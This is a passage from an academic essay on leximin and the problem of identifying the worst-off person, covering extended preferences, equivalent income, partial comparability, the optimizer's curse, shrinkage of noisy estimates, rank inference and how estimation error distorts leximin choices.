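Harsanyi tried to derive interpersonal comparisons from extended preferences, which are preferences between whole lives, including who one is and what one's tastes are. For example, someone might prefer being Olga, an academic with Olga's tastes, to being Neil, a banker with Neil's tastes. A complete set of such preferences ranks everyone's possible lives in a single order, which leximin needs.

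People's extended preferences may differ, though, and then it is unclear whose should count. Harsanyi thought everyone's would agree if we described the lives fully enough, including the causes of people's tastes, such as genes and upbringing. If two people disagree about whether an adventurous life with a taste for adventure is better than a quiet life with a taste for quiet, then on his view the description has left out the causes of those tastes.

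Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejected this argument on the ground that it confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Olga's upbringing led her to value understanding more than money, so she prefers the academic's life to the banker's, even when the description of each life includes the person's tastes and their causes. Neil's upbringing gave him the opposite preference, and a longer description of the two lives won't change what either of them cares about. Broome concluded that if preferences were our only source of information about welfare, interpersonal comparisons would be impossible, and took this to refute the view that preferences are our only source.

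Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, defend the idea that people have extended preferences but deny that these can provide the comparisons. A preference theorist has to accept that each person's own preferences settle which of two situations is better for that person. It also seems that if everyone would prefer one life to another, it must be the better life. Greaves and Lederman show that these two principles can conflict. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer policy A to policy B for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under B than Neil under A, and would rather be Neil under B than Olga under A. Then:

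1. Olga is better off under A than she is under B, by her own preference.
2. Olga under B is better off than Neil under A, because everyone agrees.
3. Neil is better off under A than he is under B, by his own preference.
4. Neil under B is better off than Olga under A, because everyone agrees.

So Olga under A is better off than Olga under A, which is impossible.

The case could not arise if everyone had to rank Neil's possible lives by his preferences. But Olga can be well informed and consistent and still think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would rather they were frustrated.

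One could define rationality more strictly, so that a rational and fully informed person never has preferences that go against the facts about which life is better. Such people would then agree about Neil's lives. But if one of them preferred Olga's life and another preferred Neil's, neither life could be better than the other, nor could they be equally good. In a country of any size, almost every pair of lives belonging to different people would be incomparable, so leximin could seldom identify anyone as worst-off.

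An even stronger condition would require rational preferences to match the facts exactly. This would remove disagreement but make the theory circular. One life would be better than another because rational people prefer it, and people would be rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, when being rational includes having true beliefs about arithmetic.

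Their companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, adds that combining people's differing extended preferences runs into a problem related to Arrow's theorem. Greaves and Lederman advise preference theorists to look for another way to compare welfare. One could compare people's positions within their own rankings, as the zero-one rule does, or treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that is comparable between people, an idea few have explored.

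### Mental states and objective goods

Other theories of welfare make comparisons easier to justify. Greaves and Lederman note that if welfare consists of pleasant experience, similar brain states can ground comparisons, though this still relies on the assumption that List identified. A different worry is that people adapt to bad circumstances. Pivato observes that we might judge a "happy slave" to have lower welfare than a spoiled and self-pitying millionaire, even if the slave feels happier.

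If welfare consists of objective goods such as health, education and freedom, we can compare people's welfare without knowing their mental states. The comparison is easy when one person has less of every good. Otherwise we need a weighted index, as with Rawls's primary goods, and it isn't obvious why the same weights should apply to people with very different aims.

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 2007 that, if people's preferences differ at all, it is inconsistent to let each person's preferences settle the trade-offs within that person's life and to rank one person above another only when the first has more of every good. Pivato illustrates this with two goods, which we can take to be health and income. Suppose Dina would rather have 2 units of health and 1 of income, written (2, 1), than (1.01, 2.01), while Emil would rather have (1, 2) than (2.01, 1.01).

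- Emil with (1, 2) is worse off than Dina with (1.01, 2.01), who has more of both goods.
- Dina with (1.01, 2.01) is worse off than she would be with (2, 1), by her own preference.
- Dina with (2, 1) is worse off than Emil with (2.01, 1.01), who has more of both.
- Emil with (2.01, 1.01) is worse off than he would be with (1, 2), by his own preference.

The chain starts and ends with Emil at (1, 2). So one must either override some people's preferences about their own lives, as an index with the same weights for everyone does, or accept that a person with more of every good can be worse off.

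### Equivalent income

The economist Marc Fleurbaey and several co-authors have developed an approach that accepts the latter. It ranks people by their resources and their own preferences, without comparing feelings. One first chooses a reference level of health, $\bar h$. A person's equivalent income $y_i^*$ is the income that, together with this level of health, that person would find exactly as good as their actual income $y_i$ and health $h_i$:

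$$(y_i^*, \bar h) \sim_i (y_i, h_i)$$

The symbol $\sim_i$ means that person $i$ is indifferent between the two. Suppose Dina earns £30,000 a year and Emil £22,000, and both have health of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Dina would give up £400 a year for each extra point of health, and Emil would give up £100. With full health as the reference, Dina's equivalent income is £30,000 − (40 × £400) = £14,000.

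| Reference level of health | Dina's equivalent income | Emil's equivalent income | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | £30,000 | £22,000 | Emil |
| 80 | £22,000 | £20,000 | Emil |
| 90 | £18,000 | £19,000 | Dina |
| 100 | £14,000 | £18,000 | Dina |

The worst-off person changes when the reference level passes about 87, although nothing about Dina or Emil has changed. All the figures are exact, so better data would not settle who is worst off. Choosing the reference level is an ethical decision. One reason to choose full health is that healthy people can then be compared by income alone, whatever their tastes, while a sick person's equivalent income is lower the more they mind being sick. With a reference level of 60, how much Dina minds being sick does not affect her equivalent income.

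Dina has the same health as Emil and £8,000 more, yet she is the worst-off in the last two rows. Supporters of the approach can say that poor health is worse for her, by her own standards, than it is for Emil by his. Critics can answer that she has everything he has and more money. A simple income measure misses the man with an ordinary income and a costly illness, but this approach gives him a low equivalent income if he would pay a lot to be healthy.

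### Social choice without welfare comparisons

Equivalent incomes are sums of money, so ranking people by them may not compare their welfare at all. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) reports that most social choice theorists now reject the view, once held by both Arrow and Sen, that any satisfactory method of social choice has to compare welfare between people. They reject it because some rules avoid such comparisons by dropping Arrow's independence condition. One such rule, the Borda count, gives an option one point from each person for every option that person ranks below it, and adds up the points. Another, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's welfare so that the worst available option counts as 0 and the best as 1, and adds up the results.

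Leximin can also use rescaled numbers. Suppose someone also proposes a new road to the town that is choosing between a bus route and a clinic.

| | Bus route | Clinic | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Carla | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Without the road, each resident has one option at 0 and the other at 1. The bus route gives (0, 1, 1) and the clinic gives (1, 0, 0), so leximin favours the bus route. With the road included, the bus route still gives (0, 1, 1), but the clinic now gives (1, 0.5, 0.5), so leximin favours the clinic. The road ranks last, but proposing it changes which of the other two the town should build. The rescaled numbers are also a poor guide to who is badly off, since Ben at 4 and Carla at 9 both count as 1.

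Baccelli argues that rules of this kind do compare people, but by something other than their welfare levels, such as how many options each person ranks below a given one or how far up their own range they are. Dropping independence helps because it allows these comparisons. The old claim therefore survives if it is revised to say that social choice requires comparing either welfare or other personal data. Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had considered a similar claim and doubted that it was very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli thinks this objection misses how much the two ways around Arrow's theorem have in common.

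The revised claim is only modestly useful for leximin. One can apply the rule to equivalent incomes or to positions on a rescaled range, and it will prioritize whoever has the lowest number, but whether that person has the strongest claim to help is a separate ethical question.

### Approximate comparisons

Most of these arguments are about whether comparisons can be exact. Sen suggested in 1970 that some rough comparisons are obvious even if exact ones are impossible, and asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Pivato describes how Sen turned this into a model of partial comparability, in which each person's gains have a weight known only to lie within a range. One option is better than another if its weighted total is higher for every weight in the range. Suppose a point of welfare for Ana may count for between half and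 twice as much as a point for Ben. A policy that gives Ana 5 points and costs Ben 2 is an improvement, because her gain counts for at least 2.5. If she gains only 3 points, her gain may count for as little as 1.5 or as much as 6, so the model doesn't rank the policy.

Sen's model concerns gains and losses. Pivato's own model concerns levels, so it is closer to what leximin requires. It ranks personal states, each of which combines a person's psychology with their circumstances, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Within one person's life the ranking follows that person's preferences. Between people, the model assumes only that for any state of one person, there are circumstances that would clearly make another person better off than that, and circumstances that would clearly make them worse off. One way to construct such a ranking is to ask a jury, and to count one state as better only if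 every juror agrees. (A majority, even a large one, could produce cycles.)

Pivato argues that people already compare welfare across different psychologies when they remember being happier after leaving a job or decide whether to have treatment for depression, which may change what they want. This is some evidence that people can make such comparisons, but it doesn't show that they can make them for strangers, whose experiences they don't remember.

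The ranking may have gaps because we don't fully know the complete ranking, or because there is no fact about which of two people is better off unless the difference is large. Pivato compares the first possibility to classical physics, where one of two distant events may have happened first even if nobody can measure the times accurately enough to tell. The second is like special relativity, where some pairs of events have no order in time.

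Pivato's approximate version of maximin counts one option as at least as good as another if, for each person in the first, someone in the second is no better off. If all welfare levels can be compared, this is ordinary maximin. Suppose two people can divide 10 points of welfare between them, and their scales have the same unit but zero points that may differ by up to 2. Ordinary maximin would pick (5, 5), and without any comparisons between the two people, no division that uses all 10 points could be ruled out. The approximate rule narrows the choice to the divisions from (4, 6) to (6, 4). It rejects (3, 7), for example, because (4.5, 5.5) is better even if the second person's true level is 2 points lower than it appears.

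Pivato's *Social welfare with incomplete ordinal interpersonal comparisons* (2013) defines versions of maximin and leximin for cases where only some welfare levels can be compared between people. A simple cautious version of leximin, which may differ from Pivato's, ranks one option above another only if ordinary leximin does so for every combination of welfare levels that remains possible.

| Applicant | Possible levels of welfare |
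|---|---|
| Farah | 2 to 4 |
| Hana | 3 to 6 |
| Goran | 5 to 7 |

The ranges for Farah and Goran don't overlap, so Farah is worse off than Goran whatever their exact levels are. When a grant would harm nobody, leximin gives it to the worse-off of two people, so Farah should have it.

The ranges for Farah and Hana overlap. If Farah is at 2 and Hana at 5, a grant to Farah gives (3, 5) and a grant to Hana gives (2, 6), so Farah should get it. If Farah is at 4 and Hana at 3, a grant to Farah gives (5, 3) and a grant to Hana gives (4, 4), so Hana should get it. Cautious leximin therefore ranks neither grant above the other.

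It still removes Goran from the list, because he is certainly not the worst-off, even though his range overlaps with Hana's. It favours any policy that helps Farah or Hana and harms nobody. It would even favour a policy that put both of them at 5 and left Goran as he is, although Hana might lose a point, because Farah is now at 4 at most. But it can't pick one person from a group whose ranges overlap at the bottom, and most of an agency's difficult cases are likely to be of this kind.

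### Noisy comparisons and expected utility

A planner who thinks true welfare levels exist could assign probabilities to them instead of working with ranges. In a separate result, Pivato proved that under the following assumptions, such a planner must rank policies by the sum of everyone's expected welfare, which is utilitarianism rather than leximin.

- The planner's preferences between risky policies maximise expected utility. In other words, the planner gives each outcome a number and prefers the policy with the highest average number, weighted by probability. When the planner is unsure about people's true welfare, the number for an outcome is an average over the possibilities.
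- For any given truth about how welfare works, if every person's expected welfare is at least as high under one risky policy as under another, the first policy is at least as good.
- The planner's ranking satisfies anonymity, and the planner is not indifferent between all policies.
- The value of an outcome depends only on people's true levels of welfare, through the same formula whatever the truth turns out to be.

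The result depends mostly on the first two assumptions together, as a coin toss shows. Suppose a policy gives two people (0, 4) if the coin lands heads and (4, 0) if it lands tails, while the alternative gives them (1, 1) for certain. Each person's expected welfare is 2 with the coin and 1 without it, so the coin is better under the second assumption. But a planner who judges outcomes by the worst-off person will choose (1, 1), because the coin is sure to leave somebody at 0.

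The planner could instead apply leximin to expected welfare, which satisfies the second assumption but breaks the first. The planner regards (0, 4) and (4, 0) as equally good, so a planner who maximised expected utility would have to rank a coin toss between them no better than either. Leximin applied to expected welfare ranks the coin toss higher, because its expected welfare levels are (2, 2).

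The coin is the only source of uncertainty about welfare in this example, so leximin is ruled out even without noise in the comparisons. Harsanyi showed in 1955 that similar assumptions about risk lead to a weighted sum of utilities. In Pivato's version, the last two assumptions make the weights equal and keep them from depending on the unknown truth. Noise matters only because the planner must use expected levels instead of true ones. *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) also reaches a utilitarian rule, in a model where people's characters can change and their preferences may be incomplete or unknown.

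A supporter of leximin can accept the theorem and reject one of its assumptions. The second assumption is the natural one to reject, because a gamble that improves everyone's prospects may be certain to turn out badly for someone. The planner also needs the right probabilities for people's true welfare, which is a demanding requirement for anyone who began by doubting that welfare could be compared.

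### Ignorance and indeterminacy

The agency choosing between Farah and Hana should act differently depending on why their ranges overlap. If it doesn't know enough, a home visit or a medical record may help. If a visit narrows Farah's range to between 2 and 2.5 and Hana's to between 4 and 5, the grant goes to Farah. Before the visit, the agency can estimate its chance of choosing the wrong person and decide whether reducing that chance is worth the cost of the visit.

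If there is no fact about which of them is worse off, the ranges would still overlap even if the agency learned everything about both lives. Giving the grant to either person would not misidentify the worse-off one, so there would be no probability of misidentification to estimate. The agency would need another basis for its decision. It could split the grant, draw lots, or adopt a convention, such as a reference level of health, and defend that convention on ethical grounds.

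An agency will often face both ignorance about who is worse off and comparisons that have no true answer, and the width of a range doesn't show how much each contributes. If new evidence keeps narrowing the range, at least part of the problem was ignorance. If the range stops narrowing, the explanation is less clear. List distinguishes comparisons that the evidence leaves open from those that have no true answer, and there could be a fact about who is worse off even if no observation would ever reveal it. Collecting more data at that point would waste money whether the fact is undiscoverable or doesn't exist.

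## Statistics of choosing the person with the lowest estimate

We now assume that there is a fact about who is worst off, that all the estimates are on one scale, and that each person's estimate is right on average. The only remaining problem is noise in the estimates, which causes the winner's curse.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described this problem for decision-makers who pick the option with the highest estimate, and named it the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and trusts its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

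The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects an error in the original simulation. Because the normal distribution is symmetrical, the corrected figures also apply to picking the lowest of three estimates. The table restates some of them for three people whose true welfare levels are equally spaced.

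| Gap between neighbouring levels | Chance of picking the worst-off | Average amount by which the chosen estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

In the first row all three people are equally badly off, so no choice is wrong, yet the error in the estimate is largest. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) likewise argues that the curse in the original version lies in believing the estimate, and that the choice itself may be perfectly good. A reader's comment there gives an older example with a minimum. If builders bid for a contract and each makes some error in estimating the cost, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and will lose money.

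The bias doesn't depend on normal distributions. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for the person who is really worst off, and that person's estimate is right on average. So the lowest estimate is on average at or below the true lowest level, and strictly below it if noise ever puts somebody else at the bottom:

$$E\big[\min_i \hat{w}_i\big] \le \min_i E[\hat{w}_i] = \min_i w_i$$

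*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the matching result for the highest estimate from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages of curved functions.

The bias grows with the number of people. If everyone is at 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate averages about 3.5 among ten people, 2.5 among 100 and 1.1 among 10,000. An office with 100 applicants would think it had found someone in serious trouble, even though all of them are equally well off.

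### How badly off the chosen person is

In real populations people do differ, and then the lowest estimate reflects both their differences and the noise. Let true welfare be normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $t$, and let the noise have standard deviation $s$. Reliability is then

$$r = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}$$

The lowest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, $c_n$ standard deviations below the mean. For 100 people, $c_n$ is about 2.51.

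1. The real worst-off person is on average $c_n t$ below the mean.
2. The estimates are more spread out than true welfare, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2+s^2} = t/\sqrt{r}$. The lowest estimate is therefore on average $c_n t/\sqrt{r}$ below the mean.
3. Someone whose estimate is a given distance below the mean is, on average, only $r$ times that far below it in truth, because noise accounts for the rest. The chosen person's true shortfall therefore averages $r \times c_n t/\sqrt{r} = \sqrt{r}\,c_n t$.

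The table shows the results for 100 people and a reliability of 0.6, a middling value for survey answers. The last column assumes a mean of 6 and $t = 1.5$.

| | Average shortfall from the mean | Level on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | $3.24t$ | 1.1 |
| True welfare of the real worst-off person | $2.51t$ | 2.2 |
| True welfare of the chosen person | $1.94t$ | 3.1 |

The agency thinks it is helping someone at 1.1. The person it helps is at 3.1 on average, and the worst-off person is at 2.2. A rough numerical calculation suggests that the agency picks the worst-off person only about 30% of the time.

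Berman and colleagues separate these errors for firms that test several treatments and adopt the one with the best result. If we apply their identity to the lowest estimate instead of the highest, the chosen person's estimate is 2 points too low. It is 1.1 points below the true lowest level, and the other 0.9 is what they call regret, the loss from choosing the wrong person. Only the regret harms the person passed over. The 1.1 points matter if the agency uses the estimate for something else, such as deciding how large a payment to make.

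A poor measure is still much better than none. The chosen person's average shortfall is proportional to the square root of $r$, so even a reliability of 0.25 gives half the average shortfall of the person who is really worst off. Picking someone at random gives an average shortfall of zero.

Agencies usually select a group, so the useful figure is the share of the group that doesn't belong in it. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, calculated this share for a selected top tenth under the same normal model, and by symmetry their figures also apply to a bottom tenth. When noise is as large as the true differences, so that reliability is 0.5, about 53% of those selected aren't in the true bottom tenth. At a reliability of 0.8 the share is 32%, and the mistakes are smaller, with half of the people wrongly selected within 0.28 standard deviations of the cutoff, compared with 0.53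 at a reliability of 0.5. These error rates already assume that the decision-maker knows exactly how true welfare is distributed, so better analysis of the same estimates won't remove them. Selection is somewhat easier if the distribution has heavier tails than the normal one, because a few destitute people far below everyone else are hard to miss.

### The chance of misordering two people

Many leximin choices come down to comparing two people. Suppose $i$ is worse off than $j$ by $d$, and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviations $s_i$ and $s_j$. The estimated gap then has mean $d$ and variance $s_i^2 + s_j^2$, so the chance of getting the order wrong is

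$$P(\hat{w}_i > \hat{w}_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below $z$. The formula gives the first section's 36% for two people at 4 and 5 with noise of 2. If the errors tend to move together, perhaps because one gloomy interviewer visited both people, twice their covariance comes off the variance and misordering becomes less likely.

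Berman and colleagues use this probability in their formula for expected regret, which is the gap multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly. With noise of 2 for both people:

| True gap | Chance of misordering | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2% | 0.10 |

Under leximin, a mistake over a gap of 0.5 is as much a mistake as one over a gap of 4, so someone who wants to follow the rule exactly should worry most about near-ties. If they also care how much worse off the neglected person is, they should worry most about gaps roughly as large as the noise. Taking the size of the gap into account seems more reasonable for an agency, but it departs a little from leximin.

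Settling near-ties by averaging takes many readings per person. Reducing the chance of misordering to 5% requires 22 when the gap is 1 and 87 when it is 0.5. Gaps of this size are normal near the bottom of a population. In the example with 100 people, the worst-off person and the next are on average about 0.54 points apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.2. The chance of misordering two people that far apart is 38%, and each further position that leximin has to compare adds another close pair.

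### People measured with different precision

So far everyone's estimate has been equally noisy, but an office may have years of records for some applicants and one hurried interview for others.

Take 100 applicants whose true welfare has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, as before. The noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 50 of them and 2 for the other 50. The person who is really worst off is equally likely to be in either half. But the estimates for the badly measured half are spread much more widely, so the lowest estimate belongs to someone in that half about 94% of the time. An agency using raw estimates would therefore select people mostly because it had little information about them.

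Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the mean, and further the noisier it is:

$$\tilde{w}_i = m + r_i(\hat{w}_i - m), \qquad r_i = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s_i^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is 0.9 for the well-measured half and 0.36 for the other. The agency has to learn $m$ and $t$ from everyone's estimates together, which is the central idea of what statisticians call a compound decision. Gu and Koenker explain it with a problem that Herbert Robbins posed in 1951, adapted here to applicants. Each applicant is either in crisis, at −1, or managing, at +1, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the agency has only one applicant's reading, the natural guess goes by its sign, so a reading of −0.5 suggests a crisis. But if all the readings together show that 90% of applicants are managing, then an applicant with a reading of −0.5 has a 77% probability of managing, and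 only readings below about −1.1 make a crisis more likely than not.

Shrinkage can change the order of the estimates only when some people are measured more precisely than others. When everyone is measured equally well, it moves all the estimates by the same rule, so it corrects them without changing who is chosen.

| | Raw estimates | Shrunk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen person is from the badly measured half | 94% | 6% |
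| Chosen person's true welfare, on average | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The shrunk estimates do better by a full point, but they almost never pick anyone from the badly measured half, even though that group contains the worst-off person half of the time. Under this model, the spread of the shrunk estimates is inversely proportional to the spread of the raw ones, so the shrunk estimates pick from the well-measured half exactly as often as the raw ones pick from the badly measured half.

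In an example with two applicants, Irene is measured precisely and has a raw estimate of 3, while Jonas is measured imprecisely and has a raw estimate of 0.5. Shrinkage moves Irene's estimate to 3.3 and Jonas's to 4.0. The probability that Irene is the worse off of the two is about 71%. But Jonas's true level is much less certain, and the chance that he is below 2 is nearly 5%, against 0.3% for Irene. An agency looking for people who are extremely badly off therefore has more reason to look at Jonas.

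Gu and Koenker therefore recommend ranking people by the probability that they are in the group the agency is looking for. In one of their examples, 5% of the units have a true value of 5, another 10% are at 0.5 and the rest are at −1, with noise that varies a lot between units. They compared two rules for finding the top 5%, each allowing at most 10% of its selections to be wrong. Ranking by the probability of being above zero found 39% of the units at 5, compared with 69% when ranking by the probability of being in the top 5%. The first rule ranked units that were certainly a little above zero ahead of units that might well be far above it. A welfare office using a similar rule would put people who are clearly somewhat poor ahead of people who may be destitute.

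All of this assumes that the precision of an estimate is unrelated to the person's welfare, which is often doubtful. People without a fixed address or a bank account leave few records, and many of them are badly off. If the badly measured applicants average 4 instead of 6, Jonas's estimate should shrink towards 4, which puts him at 2.7, below Irene. Shrinking his estimate towards the general average would have made him look better off because he belongs to a group that the agency knows little about.

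### Comparing policies by their lowest estimates

Noise also distorts comparisons between policies. Suppose that everyone in a town of 100 people has a welfare level of 5 under the present policy and would have 6 under a new one. The town has long experience of the present policy, so the noise in its welfare estimates has a standard deviation of 1 for that policy and 2 for the new one. The lowest estimate averages 2.5 under the present policy and 1.0 under the new one. Maximin applied to these estimates will usually keep the present policy, although the new one is better for everyone.

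The mean of 100 independent estimates, by contrast, has a tenth of the noise in each one. The town would therefore estimate average welfare at 5 give or take 0.1 under one policy and 6 give or take 0.2 under the other, and would almost never put the two in the wrong order. A minimum depends on the one estimate that noise has pushed down furthest, so adding more people makes it less accurate. This is a practical argument for utilitarianism over maximin and leximin if the decision-maker uses raw estimates, but it doesn't affect which rule is right when welfare is known.

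Shrinking the estimates first reverses the bias instead of removing it. In the earlier example of 100 people, the lowest shrunk estimate averages 3.1 when reliability is 0.6 and 3.9 when it is 0.3. The true lowest level is 2.2 in both cases, so the policy with noisier estimates now looks better. Multiplying each person's distance from the mean by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$ would bring the lowest estimate to 2.2 on average. That is right for comparing the lowest positions under two policies, but it gives too low an estimate for the particular person who appears to be worst off.

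Audits of AI models have the same problem when they compare how well a model performs for different groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising such differences, including the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, and found that noise inflates all of them. For the variance between groups they derived the size of the error. If $Y_k$ is the measured performance for group $k$, $\mu_k$ the true performance and $\sigma_k$ the standard error, then with $K$ groups

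$$E[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

In one simulation by Lum and colleagues, a model is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups of 50 people. Each group's estimated accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the best and worst groups typically appear more than 25 points apart. In another simulation, they divided 5,000 people into increasing numbers of equal-sized groups, and the apparent differences grew as the groups got smaller. A developer who splits users into smaller groups to find the worst-served one will therefore find one that looks worse, even if the model treats everyone alike.

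Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the estimate of the variance across groups, but not a margin of error obtained by bootstrapping (resampling the data many times and recalculating). Resampling adds a second layer of noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract that too. When all groups truly had equal performance, the 95% intervals from the uncorrected and once-corrected methods never contained the true variance of zero, while those from the double correction contained it more than 99% of the time.

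They also trained a model to predict incomes in American census data and measured how often it recognised high earners in each group. The uncorrected figures indicated clear differences between racial groups and between age groups. With the double correction, the intervals included zero. Auditors could avoid noisy figures by dropping small groups, but Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalise already marginalised people. Dropping them would be especially odd for maximin, since a small group can easily be the worst-off one.

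### When corrections help

Correcting the winner's estimate may make it more accurate without improving the choice of winner. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and compared nine ways of correcting the estimate for the winner. No method was best at everything. When the treatments were equally good, the least biased estimates came from cross-fitting, which splits the data in half, picks a winner in each half, estimates its effect from the other half, and averages the two results. When one treatment was much better, the uncorrected estimate was hard to improve on. Choosing by the uncorrected estimates also gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed at all.

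The misordering formula shows that splitting the sample makes a wrong choice more likely, because fewer readings are used to choose. With a welfare gap of 1, a noise standard deviation of 2 and four readings per person, an agency that uses all the readings chooses the wrong person 24% of the time. If it sets two readings per person aside to get an unbiased estimate of the chosen person's welfare, it chooses wrongly 31% of the time. It is therefore sensible for an agency with one sample to choose using all of it, then correct the chosen person's estimate for selection bias.

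Splitting the sample also works only against noise. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that it can fail completely when a statistical model supplies the estimates and the model itself is biased. They simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, and arranged the simulation so that no assignment could raise expected employment above what random assignment achieves. Standard methods, which use a model both to choose the assignment and to predict its results, reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees, obtained in similar ways, range from 22% to 75%. (After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind those estimates produced new ones that don't rely on a model and, by their account, rigorously establish gains.)

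A small example in their paper shows how the bias survives. Suppose that nearly all past refugees went to town B, where those with more education did better. The data can't show whether education helps everywhere or only in B. Many methods for fitting a model handle such uncertainty by keeping all the estimated effects small, so here they attribute half of the benefit to education in general and half to education in B. The model then implies that sending the less educated to town A will help them, even if the town makes no difference. A second model trained on fresh data splits the benefit in the same way, so it appears to confirm the imaginary gain. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model and used it to optimise a decision. Of these, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the result.

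An agency that predicts welfare from records can make the same mistake. If its model underestimates the welfare of seasonal workers, the lowest predictions will include too many of them, and a model trained on the other half of the records will repeat the error. This is the fixed error described in the first section, concentrated among the people the rule selects. To detect it, the agency needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as visits to a random sample of those selected and those passed over.

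### Who could be the worst-off

An agency can also ask which people might be the worst-off, given the noise. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) develops a method for this, and *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that implements it. The method works as follows, with ranks counted from the bottom.

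1. For every pair, calculate the difference between the two estimates and its standard error.
2. Simulate the noise many times. Each time, divide the error in every difference by its standard error and record the largest result. The value that 95% of these results stay below determines how wide to make the intervals.
3. For each person, count those whose interval shows them to be definitely worse off, $L$, and those who are definitely better off, $H$. Among $p$ people, this person's rank is between $L + 1$ and $p - H$.
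4. Anyone with $L = 0$ could be the worst-off.

The second step gives a probability of about 95% that all the intervals are correct at once. This is needed because, if 50 people were all equally well off, testing each of their 1,225 pairs separately at the usual 5% level would find about 61 differences that don't exist.

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method with five areas of the United States, which they rank by how far children from poorer families rise in the income distribution. Albany has the lowest estimate, 0.331, and Jordan the next lowest, 0.413. Albany's standard error is tiny, but Jordan's is 0.05, so Jordan's true value could be below Albany's. The other three areas are clearly above Albany, so only Albany and Jordan could be the worst.

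Mogstad and colleagues then ranked the 50 most populous commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. One measure was the average adult income rank of children who grew up in a zone with parents at the 25th percentile. This measure is precise, and only three zones could be the worst by it. But a zone may do badly on it because of which families live there. The economists Raj Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren had therefore used data on families who moved to estimate the effect of each zone itself. By this second measure, 48 of the 50 zones could be the worst at the 95% confidence level, and 23 still could at 5%. A government choosing where to invest would want to know the effect of the place, so the second measure is better in principle, but it is too imprecise to be much use for finding the worst-off area.

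A set of 48 candidates leaves the agency unable to choose, as cautious leximin did with Farah and Hana. Gu and Koenker describe a 1950 result of Raj Bahadur's that counts against both sharing the money among all the candidates and drawing lots, though these might seem fairest. When all the estimates are equally precise and the aim is to select the highest true values, picking only the highest estimate does better on average than any rule that spreads the selection over several candidates because a test couldn't separate them. The same holds for selecting the lowest. The person with the lowest estimate is still the most likely to be the worst-off, however many others might be, and a lottery would on average send the grant to someone better off. Someone can still prefer a lottery on grounds of fairness, because it gives each candidate a chance, but the statistics don't support it.

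## How small errors change a whole leximin choice

Leximin compares the second-worst-off position only if the lowest levels are exactly equal, and two noisy estimates almost never are. Suppose one option gives two people (2, 3) and another gives them (2, 8). With the true numbers, leximin chooses (2, 8). But an agency that estimates each lowest level separately, with a standard error of 0.01, might get 2.006 for (2, 3) and 1.997 for (2, 8). It would then choose (2, 3) without comparing 3 with 8. The agency would make this error half the time, even if its estimates were a hundred times more precise, because any noise breaks the tie.

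Near-ties cause a similar problem. In *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022) describe two groups with levels, on a scale from 0 to 1, of (0, 1) under one option and (0.01, 0.01) under the other. (Their "leximax" is the rule called leximin here.) Leximin picks (0.01, 0.01). If the estimates could be off by 0.01, the right choice might instead be (0, 1), where the second group's estimated level is 0.99 higher.

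Small estimation errors have little effect on the welfare level of the worst-off position. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, the lowest level under the chosen option is at most $2\delta$ below the best achievable, because the estimated lowest levels of the chosen option and the option with the highest true lowest level can each be wrong by $\delta$. The same errors can lead to a choice with very different levels at every higher position.

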